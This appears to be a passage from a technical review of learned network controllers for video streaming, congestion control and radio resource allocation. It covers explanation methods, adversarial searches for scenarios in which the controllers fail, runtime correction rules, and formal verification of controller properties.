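A controller that receives forecasts is harder to explain, since it may lower a bitrate because the network is slow now or because the network is forecast to slow down. *SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two reasons by adding a trend to each term. In one example, throughput has risen from 12.3 to 15.7 Mbps but is forecast to fall to 9.7 Mbps, which SIA represents as inc(tput, High, Dropping).

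To explain a single action, it calculates an influence score for each measurement k:

ISₖ = D(Pₖ ‖ P₀) × m(aₜ, aₖ)

Pₖ is the distribution of the controller's past actions when measurement k was in its present symbolic state, and P₀ is the average of these distributions over all measurements. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as two distributions become more different. The factor m is close to 1 when the controller's action aₜ resembles aₖ, the action most often seen with that state, and smaller when it does not. A measurement scores highly if its present state usually occurs with a distinctive action and the controller has just taken a similar one.

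SIA takes about 0.65 milliseconds to produce an explanation, against 141 for SHAP and 159 for LIME, because it looks up past counts while the other two run the controller on many altered inputs. But a score based on those counts measures association in past records, so if throughput and delivery time always moved together, both could score highly even though the policy used only one of them. SIA can also explain little until it has collected enough records.

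Jabbari and colleagues found a design flaw in a version of Pensieve that received bandwidth forecasts. Its bandwidth input contained three past values, the current value and four forecasts, while its throughput input contained seven past values and the current one. Its actions were most closely associated with the bandwidth forecasts one and two steps ahead and with the throughput value two steps in the past. The team took this throughput result as a sign that the policy had confused positions in the list with moments in time.

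After retraining with both inputs in the same layout, the controller's average bitrate was 9.0% above that of a version without forecasts, compared with 1.8% for the flawed version. Overall reward improved less, by 3.4% for the redesigned version and 1.7% for the flawed one. The redesign also added forecasts of throughput and download delay and used a different forecasting model, so the new layout may not account for the whole improvement.

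SIA also revealed a fault in the user-scheduling controller's reward, which included a fairness term based on all the data each user had received so far. As these totals grew, a single decision hardly affected the term, so the reward did little to keep the controller fair. An engineer can correct this kind of error directly because it is in a formula that a person wrote.

Like SymbXRL, SIA can replace actions without retraining the controller. It finds the action that had the highest average reward in past transitions similar to the forecast transition, and overrides the controller if the expected improvement is large enough. This raised a slicing controller's cumulative reward by about 25%. Large forecast errors can make SIA choose the wrong action, but small errors often have no effect because the forecast value stays in the same category.

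### Explanation by expected consequences

An operator may care less about what a controller noticed than about what it expects to happen. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2023), in *CrystalBox*, explain an action by splitting the total reward it should lead to into the parts that make up the reward. For video, this gives

Q(s, a) = Q_quality(s, a) + Q_change(s, a) + Q_stall(s, a)

where each term is the expected future contribution of that part if the controller takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. CrystalBox learns the terms from examples. It runs the controller on training traces, sometimes with an exploratory first action, and records the quality, quality changes and stalls that follow.

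Maguro chose a medium bitrate in one state and a high bitrate in a second state with a very similar history. LIME identified the same inputs as important in both states and for both bitrates, so it couldn't explain the difference. CrystalBox predicted that a high bitrate would lead to stalling in the first state but not in the second. That explanation requires no knowledge of the controller's inputs.

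The earlier example of a player with 6 seconds of buffered video on a 1 Mbps link illustrates such a breakdown, counting only the next segment. Staying at 2.85 Mbps scores +2.85 for quality, 0 for change and −23.22 for stalling. Dropping to 0.75 Mbps scores +0.75 for quality, −2.10 for change and 0 for stalling. The breakdown shows that dropping is better because it avoids the stall.

CrystalBox can also alert an operator when it predicts a large drop in quality or a long stall, potentially before viewers notice. It takes less than 10 milliseconds. On traces not used in training, it caught a high proportion of both events with few false alarms. Methods that estimated the future by sampling from recorded traces caught more of the large quality drops than CrystalBox did, but missed every long stall.

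These predictions come from the same kind of traces that the controller trained on, so the explanation can fail together with the controller. If capacity never fell below 3 Mbps in those traces, CrystalBox would have had no example of a stall like the 5.4-second one above and might predict no stall. The operator would then get a reassuring explanation for a harmful action. Patel and colleagues tested the alerts on traces from the usual sources, so their results give little evidence of how the alerts perform after a shift.

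CrystalBox is a separate model from the policy, and its forecasts need not match anything the policy computes. This matters more to an engineer who wants to know why the policy acted than to an operator who wants a warning. CrystalBox can also help with reward design. When the stall weight was 100, the predicted stall penalty was the main reason for most bitrate drops in seemingly good conditions, and weights of 25 and 10 produced fewer such drops.

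### Policies with built-in explanations

All of these methods explain a policy from the outside, so the explanation and the policy can disagree. Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, avoid this by building the explanation into the policy. The researchers, who work at Ericsson, use the form

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx + b

where x is the list of inputs, b is a list of constants, and a neural network calculates the weights θ(x) afresh for each input. Each input's contribution to an action is its value times its weight. These contributions and the constant add up exactly to the action's score, so there is no fidelity to measure.

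In a simulation with three users and three base stations, each user's device chose which stations to connect to. Over 15 episodes, the self-explaining policy averaged a return of 1.805 without the constants and 1.780 with them, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary neural network and 1.428 for the best hand-written rule. The differences between the three learned policies were much smaller than the variation in their returns, so making the policy readable barely reduced performance here. But a real base station serves far more than three users.

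The exact sum explains less than it seems to, because an unreadable network produces the weights. When one device disconnected from a station, Nowosadko and colleagues could list the inputs that counted for and against disconnecting, but they called their explanation hypothetical. An engineer can't tell how the weights would change in unfamiliar conditions. A training penalty can make the weights change more smoothly from one input to the next, but a heavier penalty reduced the return.

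DeRAN, a system for open radio access networks, instead trains a readable student policy that acts on concepts named by operators. According to *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each concept's value can depend only on the measurements assigned to it. A congestion concept, for example, could not draw on an unrelated signal reading. This restriction is a useful safeguard that Agua lacks, but it doesn't guarantee that a concept matches its name, because DeRAN learns the values indirectly from the original controller's outputs, without labelled examples.

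### Whether explanations help operators decide when to trust a controller

None of these experiments tested whether operators make better decisions with an explanation than without one. Fidelity doesn't measure this, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge in their workshop paper, and the substitutions that raised rewards were automatic, so they didn't test an operator's judgement. Agua's comparison with human descriptions covered 16 states, and the team left a large study with operators to future work.

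*SPOTting the Future* (2026) comes closer to the right question in a neighbouring field, traffic signal control. In its case study, a learned agent recommends when to change the lights, and a human operator must decide whether to follow or override the recommendation. The demonstration uses a simulated junction and a disruption designed to expose what SHAP misses. It shows that an explanation can contain the information an operator needs. This is necessary, but it does not show whether operators would use the information correctly.

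Clearer wording may help staff, particularly those who don't know what a SHAP score is. Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn SHAP scores into plain sentences for non-specialists. They tested this on models that estimate the quality of optical transmission, a task in which nobody has to decide whether to override a controller.

The closest evidence on working operators comes from security. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) concludes that explanations suited to an analyst's role and workflow can improve understanding and help analysts sort alerts faster and respond more confidently. Like network operators, security analysts have to act on a model's output under pressure, but they judge individual alerts. A congestion controller makes its next choice within milliseconds, so its operator can only decide whether to leave it running. Greater confidence helps only if that decision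 is right.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised study of 70 people without AI expertise, 37 of whom received explanations of an agent's behaviour. The researchers hypothesised that these participants would identify the causes of failures more accurately and trust the agent more. Identifying causes accurately is close to what a network operator needs, but greater trust could be harmful, since an agent that has just failed may deserve less.

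Trust can be a misleading measure. Suppose a controller proposes 100 actions, of which 80 are good and 20 bad, and operators without explanations accept 60% of each kind. They accept 12 bad actions and make 56 correct decisions. If persuasive explanations raise acceptance to 90% of each kind, the operators make 74 correct decisions but accept 18 bad actions. Trust and overall accuracy have both risen, but the operators have become worse at catching failures. A useful study would report how often operators accept bad actions separately from how often they reject good ones. It would also take many of its bad actions from conditions outside the training data, where the explanations are least reliable.

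## Searching for network conditions in which a controller fails

Explanation methods can only be applied to states that someone has recorded or generated. To find the states that matter most, engineers can use a program that constructs network conditions in which a controller performs badly. The program only has to run the controller and read its score, so it also works on controllers that nobody can interpret.

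### Low scores and avoidable failures

Average scores on recorded traces hide rare failures. Suppose a congestion controller uses 98% of a link's capacity on 999 traces and 6% on one. Its average is 97.9%, so an operator who compares averages would prefer it to a rival that averages 97% and never fails. The recorded traces may also contain no failures. If capacity can take ten values during each chunk of a 48-chunk video, there are 10⁴⁸ possible traces, and no collection covers more than a tiny part of them.

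The obvious search, for conditions in which the controller scores low, mostly finds outages. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvNet* that such a search could cut throughput to zero or drop every packet. Any controller would fail in those conditions, so the result provides no information about the one under test.

The earlier video player has 6 seconds of video buffered and scores −20.37 if it repeats 2.85 Mbps on a 1 Mbps link. The best choice, 1.2 Mbps, takes 4.8 seconds to download and scores 1.20 − 1.65 = −0.45. The player's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable score, is therefore 19.92.

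Now suppose capacity drops to 0.1 Mbps and the player correctly requests the lowest bitrate, 0.3 Mbps. The segment takes 12 seconds, the picture freezes for 6, and the score is 0.30 − 2.55 − 25.80 = −28.05. This score is lower than in the first case, but no other bitrate would have done better, so the regret is zero. A search for low scores would return this second case. A search for high regret would return the first, where the controller made a mistake that engineers could fix.

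### Earlier search methods

Researchers looked for avoidable failures before the current systems existed. In *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to generate conditions in which a video or congestion controller performs badly although good performance is feasible. They also used these conditions to make learned controllers more robust.

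*CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) instead uses a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of 500 traces, runs a congestion controller on each, and produces the next generation by favouring the traces on which the controller performs worst. The traces vary the link's capacity in one mode and add competing traffic in the other. The capacity mode fixes the total number of packets the link can carry and limits longer-term swings in its rate, which rules out a complete outage.

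CC-Fuzz found conditions in which a simulator's version of BBR slowed down and never recovered. After a needless retransmission, BBR matched an acknowledgement to the wrong copy of a packet and so underestimated capacity. After about ten such errors, it had discarded its last correct estimate. Ray and Seshan also proposed a "realism score" that would favour traces on which at least a few controllers do well, an idea close to regret. Their search did not cover random packet loss, which is common on wireless links.

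Indago, a 2024 method, tries to save time by predicting failures. According to *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026), Indago trains a second model to predict whether a controller will fail in a given scenario. It then uses that model's gradients, which indicate how each condition affects the prediction, to move towards scenarios where failure is more likely.

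AdvNet extends the 2019 method to real Linux code running in an emulator. It scores each set of conditions by how far one congestion controller falls behind another. Ahmed and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on which controller is used for comparison. When the score counted throughput and delay equally, only 6 of 16 other controllers exposed a large weakness in BBR. They also found that the highest score in a noisy search is partly luck. When they reran the top-scoring conditions, the score was significantly lower on average, so AdvNet spends the last tenth of its time rerunning its best candidates.

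### How REGUARD searches

REGUARD, the system that Hè and colleagues built, searches directly for regret. For a controller π and a scenario e, it defines regret as

R(e) = J(π*ₑ; e) − J(π; e)

where J is the expected total reward and π*ₑ is the best policy for that scenario. A scenario is a sequence of conditions, one for each step, so it can include a capacity drop at a particularly bad moment.

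The operator first sets limits on feasible scenarios, such as a maximum capacity, a loss rate of at most 0.01%, or a limit on how fast capacity can change. A reinforcement-learning agent then builds scenarios one step at a time, observing the state of the system under the controller and choosing the next conditions. For Pensieve, it sets the capacity during the next chunk. For Sage, it sets the link's capacity and, in some configurations, its loss and delay. For Park, a controller that balances load across ten servers, it sets the size and arrival time of the next job.

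The controller's weights stay fixed while the agent trains. The agent's reward is the controller's regret, so the agent learns which sequences of conditions cause the controller to make avoidable mistakes.

Calculating regret requires the best achievable score, which is usually impossible to compute for a long scenario. REGUARD therefore runs a portfolio of hand-written rules under the same conditions and uses the highest score among them. For Sage, the portfolio is BBR, Cubic and NewReno, an older scheme that reacts to packet loss. Suppose Sage scores 0.30, BBR 0.80, Cubic 0.35 and NewReno 0.32. The estimated regret is 0.50, whereas comparing Sage with Cubic alone would give 0.05.

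A fair comparison needs identical conditions for every controller. REGUARD gives Sage and each of the controllers it is compared with a separate emulated link with its own queue, applies every change to all the links at the same moment, and discards steps in which the links fall out of sync. For Park, it copies the simulator's state and runs three simple rules on the same jobs from that state. One of the rules, least completion time, picks the server expected to finish the job first.

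Pensieve's reference is instead an oracle that is given the capacity during the next few chunks, tries every possible sequence of bitrates, and picks the one with the highest QoE.

### What the lower bound certifies

No rule in the portfolio can beat the true optimum, so the measured gap cannot be larger than the true one. If REGUARD finds a scenario with a gap of 0.50, the controller's worst-case regret is at least 0.50. Hè and colleagues also prove a stronger result about how close the scenario they find, ẽ, comes to the worst one:

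R(ẽ) ≥ max R(e) − ε − δ(e*)

Here ε is how far the search fell short of the largest gap it could have measured, and δ(e*) is how far the portfolio fell short of the optimum in the true worst scenario, e*. If both are small, the search has come close to the worst case.

Nobody knows how large ε is after a real search. Hè and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is conditional, and they don't claim that any particular learning algorithm makes ε small. REGUARD can therefore prove that a controller has a serious flaw but not that it has none. A small gap might mean that the controller is sound or that the search missed its weakness. The result also applies only to the scenarios the operator allowed.

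Even a large gap between Pensieve and the oracle needs careful interpretation, because the oracle knows upcoming capacity and a real player does not. If capacity collapses without warning just after the player requests a large chunk, the oracle would have requested a small one. Part of Pensieve's measured regret therefore comes from not knowing the future, which no real controller could avoid.

### The failures it found

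REGUARD found much larger gaps than the other searches did:

| Controller | Measure | Gap on ordinary traces | Largest gap from another search | Gap from REGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Logarithm of lost QoE | 1.09 | 4.00 (random search) | 4.84 |
| Sage | Performance lost | 1.7% | 40.7% (random search) | 63.8% |
| Park | Performance lost | 0.3% | 7.1% (Gilad and colleagues) | 43.5% |

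These are averages over the scenarios that each search produced. Hè and colleagues summarise the losses as 43–64% for all three controllers, but their detailed results give percentages only for Sage and Park. On its original scale, Pensieve's gap was about seven times as large as the gap found by random search.

In the most striking failure, Sage's throughput fell 94% below BBR's on a fast link with intermittent packet loss. BBR stayed close to the link's capacity, while Sage reacted to the losses as if the link were congested. The portfolio probably helped expose this failure, because Cubic also does badly on such links, and comparing Sage with Cubic alone might have made Sage look normal.

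Sage also recovered slowly from sudden drops in capacity. When a link went from 150 to 5 Mbps, Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11 and took more than nine seconds to restore it to half its earlier size. BBR restored its window to half in 50 milliseconds and soon reached 1,342 packets. A bigger window isn't always better, since a 5 Mbps link would need about three seconds to deliver that many packets. But Sage's window also grew slowly after capacity returned. At the end of the longest slow period, it took 1.85 seconds to exceed 100 packets, while BBR's passed 1,000 in less than a second.

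Park's mistake is the easiest to understand. In REGUARD's scenarios, it sent 76.3% of jobs to one slow server, compared with 5.6% under ordinary workloads. At least one fast server was idle at 98% of these decisions. The least-completion-time policy sent 80.6% of the same jobs to fast servers, so the workload itself was manageable.

The result for Pensieve is less convincing as a practical warning. Hè and colleagues show that it often requests bitrates that a very slow link can't support, which is a real flaw. But in the most extreme case they report, capacity was only 0.001 Mbps, and Pensieve chose 4,300 kbps while the oracle chose 300 kbps. A four-second segment would take almost five hours to download at Pensieve's bitrate and 20 minutes at the oracle's, so the viewer would have left in either case. Because the stall penalty grows without limit, a search for high regret can still end up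 in near-outages unless the operator sets a sensible minimum capacity.

This may also help explain why random search, which sampled each condition across its entire range, did so well on Pensieve. Indago, Genet and the method of Gilad and colleagues found gaps of only 1.19 to 1.29, barely above the figure for ordinary traces. REGUARD also had the advantage of optimising the measure used in the comparison, whereas Genet, for example, is designed to choose training conditions.

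Ahmed and colleagues, who include all five creators of the 2019 method, write that it measured how far a controller fell short of a model of the optimum. Hè and colleagues instead describe it as a search for low raw reward, which would explain its weak results. The two methods are therefore more alike than Hè and colleagues' description suggests, and differ more in how they search and what they use as a reference.

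### Turning failures into rules

REGUARD uses the same comparisons to correct the controller while it runs. For each scenario with high regret, it looks for states from which the successful reference did better than the controller, and compares the actions the two took. It labels a state "back off" if the controller was too aggressive, "push harder" if it was too cautious, and "abstain" if the evidence is weak or ambiguous.

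A rule-learning program then looks for simple conditions that predict these labels. It expresses each condition as a percentile of the controller's ordinary readings, so "high loss" might mean a value in the top 5%. One of the rules for Sage tells it to push harder if

- loss is in the top 5% of ordinary values and has just risen sharply,
- the round-trip time is in the lowest quarter, and
- the recent delivery rate is in the lowest tenth.

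Congestion normally fills a queue and raises the round-trip time, so heavy loss without extra delay suggests that something else is dropping packets.

When a rule applies to Sage, REGUARD raises or lowers Sage's output by a fixed step. For Pensieve, the rules limit the range of bitrates, and the player uses the bitrate in that range that Pensieve ranks highest. For Park, they restrict which servers it may use. If no rule applies, REGUARD leaves the controller's action unchanged. The learned policy therefore stays in control, whereas a fallback heuristic would replace it.

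After one round, the rules had reduced the gap by 85% for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park in REGUARD's own scenarios that the rule learner had not seen. They also narrowed the small gaps on ordinary traces by 19 to 36%. They transferred unevenly to scenarios from other searches. Pensieve's rules removed 75% of the gap in random scenarios but only 22% in Indago's.

Hè and colleagues repeated the process, each time searching for new failures in the protected controller and relearning the rules from all the evidence. Sage's gap fell from 63.8% to 15.3%, then to 3.8%, where it stayed in the third round. This test is demanding because the search can adapt to the rules. As with any search, though, the remaining failures may just be harder to find.

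The rules add little computation at run time. Sage must decide every 10 milliseconds, and the rules raised the share of that time it uses from 41% to at most 50%. The heavy computation, which includes training the search agent and running several controllers side by side, happens before deployment.

Readable rules also let an engineer catch a bad correction, because the engineer can see which links to test. The rule for Sage could be wrong on a link with a very small queue, where real congestion causes loss with almost no added delay. Pushing harder there would make the loss worse and could crowd out other senders. Hè and colleagues left fairness between senders to future work, so their results can't rule out such crowding.

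### Why fine-tuning did harm

The usual remedy for a newly discovered failure is to train the controller on it. In Hè and colleagues' example, retrained versions of Sage sent faster on the lossy link but still fell well short of what was achievable, and they lost throughput on a benchmark that the original had handled well. Across the three controllers, retraining widened the gap on ordinary traces by up to 24% for Pensieve, 81% for Park and about 15 times for Sage.

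Their explanation is that all inputs share the same weights, so training that makes Sage more aggressive when packets are lost also changes how it behaves on links without packet loss. A rule avoids this because it applies only when its conditions are met.

The choice of training data may have added to the problem. The team fine-tuned Sage on its own runs in the difficult scenarios, and those runs may have contained few good actions to learn from. Adding BBR's successful runs might have worked better, since Sage originally learned from runs of hand-written schemes.

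### CCLab's comparison with hand-written controllers

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) concluded in *CCLab* that learned congestion controllers are not unusually fragile, though REGUARD's results might suggest otherwise. They trained a separate adversary, also with reinforcement learning, against each of several learned and hand-written controllers. The learned ones were Orca and Canopy, a newer controller whose training includes formal verification to make it more robust.

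The adversary's first objective was to minimise the reward used to train Orca and Canopy. The results were hard to compare because BBR and Vegas used less of the link but also had shorter queues, which could have been an ordinary trade-off rather than a failure. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the objective to reducing utilisation, the share of capacity that the controller used, without letting queueing delay fall below its normal level.

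In one set of tests, the adversary directly corrupted an input that all four controllers use, the minimum round-trip time, which estimates the path's delay when its queues are empty. The adversary could raise or lower this value by up to 50%. Utilisation fell by 2.6 percentage points for Canopy and 7.7 for Orca, compared with 10.6 for Vegas and 14.7 for BBR. With errors of at most 5%, only BBR lost more than one percentage point of utilisation.

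Canopy's result may be partly due to its longer queue. Its normal queueing delay was 19 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 6 for the others. Packets waiting in a queue keep a link busy when the sender briefly slows down, so Canopy could make larger errors before the link went idle. The longer queue also increases delay for the link's users.

Another set of tests changed the network and left the inputs alone. The adversary varied capacity between 1 and 96 Mbps, with a limit on its average change from step to step. Without this limit, it had produced traces that jumped constantly between the two extremes, which would defeat almost any controller. Chen and colleagues ran every controller on the worst trace that each adversary produced, and compared the results with random traces under the same limits:

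| Controller | Type | Utilisation on random traces | Lowest utilisation on adversarial traces | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7.0 |
| Orca | Learned | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12.1 |
| Vegas | Hand-written | 65.2% | 48.4% | 16.7 |
| Illinois | Hand-written | 98.7% | 80.3% | 18.4 |
| Cubic | Hand-written | 94.5% | 75.7% | 18.8 |
| LP | Hand-written | 85.6% | 56.0% | 29.6 |

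The learned controllers changed their congestion windows far more than the hand-written schemes did, but the changes followed capacity more closely. The team had first suspected that the learned controllers did better because they adjusted their windows more smoothly. LP did worst partly because its designers meant it for background transfers that give way to other traffic. Repeated rises and falls in capacity slowly built up a queue. LP treated the resulting delay as a sign of congestion, cut its window sharply, and then grew it back too slowly to use the next rise.

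The worst trace for a controller often came from an adversary trained against a different controller. Cubic used 86.8% of capacity on the trace built against it, but only 75.7% on the one built against Vegas. For Orca, Illinois and LP, the worst known result was also 2 to 19 points worse than the one found by the controller's own adversary. These results are direct evidence that an adversarial search can stop well short of the worst case, and a good reason not to assume that ε is small in REGUARD's theorem.

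CCLab's results on retraining are also more hopeful. Chen and colleagues continued Orca's training with a mixture of ordinary and adversarial traces. With 20% adversarial traces, utilisation on the trace built against Orca rose from 85.5% to 91.7%. On random traces it fell from 95.6% to 94.7% or 90.8% (the paper gives both figures), and queueing delay on one set of ordinary traces rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds. With 80% adversarial traces, utilisation on random traces fell to 34%. Retraining on failures can evidently work if most of the training data still comes from ordinary conditions, but the right proportion may be hard to find, since training with 10% adversarial traces made Orca worse on both kinds of trace.

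### How both results can hold

REGUARD tested the congestion controller Sage, while CCLab tested Orca, which still has a classical rule underneath, and Canopy, which was trained for robustness. Neither study's results necessarily apply to the controllers tested in the other.

The tests also covered different network conditions. Sage's 94% shortfall occurred on a link that dropped packets at random. CCLab's adversary could change capacity but not add random loss, so it could not have exposed the same weakness in Orca or Canopy, if either has it.

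CCLab and REGUARD also use different measures. CCLab reports how far each controller falls below its own normal performance, while REGUARD reports how far a controller falls behind the best alternative in the same conditions. On the trace built against Orca, Orca used 85.5% of the capacity, while Cubic used 95.4% and kept a shorter queue. By REGUARD's standard, this is an avoidable failure of about ten percentage points. But Orca counts as more robust than Cubic in CCLab, because Cubic fell further on another trace. An operator deciding whether to replace Cubic with Orca would need to know about both traces.

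REGUARD searched only for failures of learned controllers, so a 64% gap for Sage does not show that BBR is safer. AdvNet found serious weaknesses in all 17 of the Linux congestion controllers it tested. When its score counted only throughput, for every controller it compared with BBR, it found conditions in which BBR fell more than 80% behind. Ahmed and colleagues traced this to a bug in the Linux kernel that BBR's way of sending packets triggered. To choose between Sage and BBR, an operator could run the same search twice, once for conditions in which Sage falls behind BBR and once for the reverse, and judge which set of conditions its own network is more likely to produce.

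## Proving properties of a controller before deployment

Formal verification can prove that a controller meets a precisely stated requirement, whereas a search that finds no failures may have missed some. A verifier takes a neural network's weights, a set of inputs, and a property that the outputs should have. It proves that the property holds for every input in the set or returns a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. If the problem is too hard, the verifier runs out of time and does neither.

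The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot cover all of them. It can also include inputs that never occurred in training. The proof therefore remains valid under distribution shift, as long as the controller's inputs stay inside the set.

### How a verifier works

A verifier looks for a violation. It asks whether there is an input x for which

P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true

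where P describes the inputs of interest, N(x) is the network's output, and Q is the opposite of the desired property. If no such x exists, the property holds.

Verification is easiest when the network's neurons each output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. Such a neuron is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of z. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. The difficulty is that a network with 48 hidden neurons, as many as Aurora has, allows 2⁴⁸ combinations of states, or nearly 300 trillion.

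Verifiers rule out most combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose a network's output is the difference between two neurons that both always equal the same input, a reading between 0 and 1. The output is always 0, but a verifier that bounds each neuron separately finds only that the output lies between −1 and 1, so it can't prove that the output stays below 0.6. If it splits the input range in half and repeats the calculation for each half, the bounds tighten to −0.5 and 0.5, and the proof succeeds. More splitting gives tighter bounds but takes longer.

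### Properties fixed at one point

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) applied whiRL, an early verifier for network controllers, to Pensieve and Aurora. whiRL can check, for example, that Pensieve never chooses its top bitrate when the buffer holds at most one chunk and recent throughput is very low. The engineer specifies the throughput value and the forbidden action.

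One of the team's questions was whether Aurora slows down when a link with a very small queue is losing at least half of its packets. Within seconds, whiRL found a case in which Aurora did not change its rate. The team had replaced Aurora's original neurons with the simpler kind described above and retrained it, so the original may not have exactly this fault. They warn readers to treat such negative results with caution.

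Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, measured how far Pensieve's inputs must move from two particular states before its decision changes. In a simple state with constant throughput, the decision could change only if the inputs moved by about 8% of their ranges. In a state where Pensieve did not clearly favor one bitrate, about 4% was enough. No change to the listed sizes of the next chunk would alter the decision in either state, even if the 750 kbps version were as large as the 4,300 kbps one.

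Dethise and colleagues' most useful result concerns 1,200 kbps, one of the bitrates that Pensieve almost never chose on recorded traces. They proved that if throughput over the last four chunks was 1,200 kbps, that bitrate is never Pensieve's most probable choice, whatever its other inputs. Pensieve occasionally picks it only because it samples its actions from a probability distribution. The proof covers inputs beyond those in the recorded traces, but it doesn't explain how the fault arose.

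### Comparing two runs of the same policy

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, criticize earlier work for checking point properties, which cover little of the input space and require an engineer to guess where to look. The criticism is slightly overstated, because some of whiRL's questions let inputs vary, though only over narrow ranges.

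Their framework, diffRL, doesn't require an engineer to know the right action for any state. It runs two copies of the same policy π on nearby inputs, x and x + s, and compares their actions. The input x can be anything in the chosen range. The policy is robust if

|π(x + s) − π(x)| ≤ d whenever every |sᵢ| ≤ ε

where sᵢ is the change in input i, ε is the largest change allowed, and d is the largest acceptable change in the action. For Pensieve, this means that slightly noisy measurements should not cause a large jump in bitrate.

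Monotonicity requires the action to move in the expected direction. The policy is increasing in input i if

π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ d whenever 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ ε and no other input changes

For example, a slightly higher throughput reading should not make Pensieve choose a much lower bitrate. The engineer reverses the subtraction to require the action to fall as an input rises.

Pensieve chooses the action with the highest of its six outputs, and existing verifiers handle this rule badly when they don't know in advance which output will be highest. diffRL therefore lists every pair of actions that would violate the property and has the verifier check each pair separately. The tests on Pensieve treated a jump of three or more bitrate levels as a violation. For throughput, this gives six forbidden pairs, such as a drop from 1,850 to 300 kbps. For that pair, the verifier checks whether any allowed x and s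 would make the first copy choose 1,850 and the second choose 300. The property fails if any forbidden pair is possible and holds otherwise. Robustness forbids jumps in both directions, so it requires twelve checks.

### What diffRL proved and refuted

Zangooei and colleagues tested Pensieve, Aurora and CMARS, a slicing controller that tries to meet each slice's service agreement with as few radio resources as possible. They let inputs change by up to 1% and gave each solver ten minutes per question. The robustness results for five cases were:

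| Policy | Questions | Proved safe | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve, middle 80% of each input's range | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Pensieve, full ranges | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| CMARS, two layers, 15 possible allocations | 56 | 42 | 14 | 0 |
| CMARS, two layers, 30 possible allocations | 210 | 208 | 2 | 0 |
| CMARS, three layers, 30 possible allocations | 210 | 189 | 4 | 17 |

The Pensieve rows describe the larger of two fully trained versions, and the CMARS rows give results from one solver, Gurobi. A single refuted question breaks the property, so none of these policies is robust over the range tested, including the one with 99% of its questions proved safe. The percentages don't measure the chance of a failure in use, because they count pairs of actions and not how often the dangerous inputs occur.

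The most striking counterexample came from the two-layer CMARS policy with 30 allocations. In a lightly loaded network, a change of at most 0.1% in the inputs raised a slice's allocation from 3 units to 29. This wastes capacity, though the waste matters less when there is little other traffic. The 15-allocation version had a smaller but more worrying jump. A tiny input change cut a slice's allocation from 9 units to 1 when queues were about half full and the slice had recently missed its targets.

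When each input was limited to the middle 70% of its range, Aurora was robust and passed two monotonicity tests, one on acknowledged packets and one on latency. All three solvers agreed. Over the full ranges, it failed all three properties, with counterexamples in which a change of at most 1% turned a clear increase in sending rate into a clear decrease. As with whiRL, the version tested was retrained with different neurons.

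The team also checked Pensieve at several points in its training. The larger version generally complied better with the throughput property as training went on, but a few violations remained at the end. On some questions, the solver proved the controller safe at one point and found a violation after further training. A proof applies to only one set of weights, so an operator that retrained a controller every day, as the Puffer team did with Fugu, would have to repeat the proofs each time. With a ten-minute limit per question, twelve questions could take one solver two hours.

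More training doesn't reliably fix the remaining faults. Eliyahu and colleagues found that the fully trained Aurora satisfied only properties it had already satisfied after the first of seven training episodes. They suspect that when rewards heavily penalize certain outcomes, the controller learns some properties quickly and doesn't learn others.

Two versions of Pensieve, one with about 103,000 parameters and the other with about 27,000, earned nearly identical rewards during training, but the smaller one left about 45% fewer verification questions undecided. This is a good reason to choose the smallest network that performs well. For CMARS with 15 possible allocations, the three-layer version broke the properties substantially more often than the two-layer one.

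The choice of solver mattered too. Gurobi represents each neuron's on or off state as a 0-or-1 variable. Marabou, which whiRL also uses, works through the cases one by one, while Alpha-Beta-CROWN relies on bounds and repeated splitting. Only two of the solvers could handle the larger Pensieve's design, and about 60% of the questions answered were answered by just one of them. Only Gurobi could settle Aurora's properties over the full ranges, but it ran out of time on some questions about the deeper CMARS policies. Running several solvers is therefore worthwhile, and an undecided result from one solver is weak evidence about the policy.

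### Training a controller to satisfy its properties

Canopy, which builds on Orca, uses a verifier during training instead of checking a finished policy. One of its properties concerns queueing delay. If delay has stayed in the top quarter of its range for several steps, the congestion window must not grow, and if delay has stayed in the bottom quarter, the window must not shrink. A separate robustness property is

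|π(s(1 + η)) − π(s)| ≤ 0.01 × π(s) for every η between −0.05 and 0.05

where π(s) is the window chosen in state s and η is the relative error in the measured queueing delay. If the window is 200 packets, an error of up to 5% may move it by at most 2 packets.

At each training step, the verifier takes a range of possible delays, keeps the other inputs at their observed values, and calculates bounds on the window that the controller would choose. It then scores how much of the resulting range is acceptable. If the window must not grow and the bounds allow anything from a cut of 3 packets to an increase of 1, the score is 3/4. A simple pass or fail would give the controller little to learn from, since most early attempts would fail. Training maximises

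(1 − λ) × Orca's usual reward + λ × the verifier's score

and the best-performing version used λ = 0.25.

Canopy's developers added random errors of at most 5% to the queueing delay that each controller observed. Orca's use of the link fell by as much as 18%, while Canopy's fell by at most 2%. The errors helped Orca on some traces, which suggests that its original choices there were poor. Orca's sensitivity probably depends on which measurement is wrong, because errors of the same size in the minimum round-trip time barely affected it in CCLab's tests.

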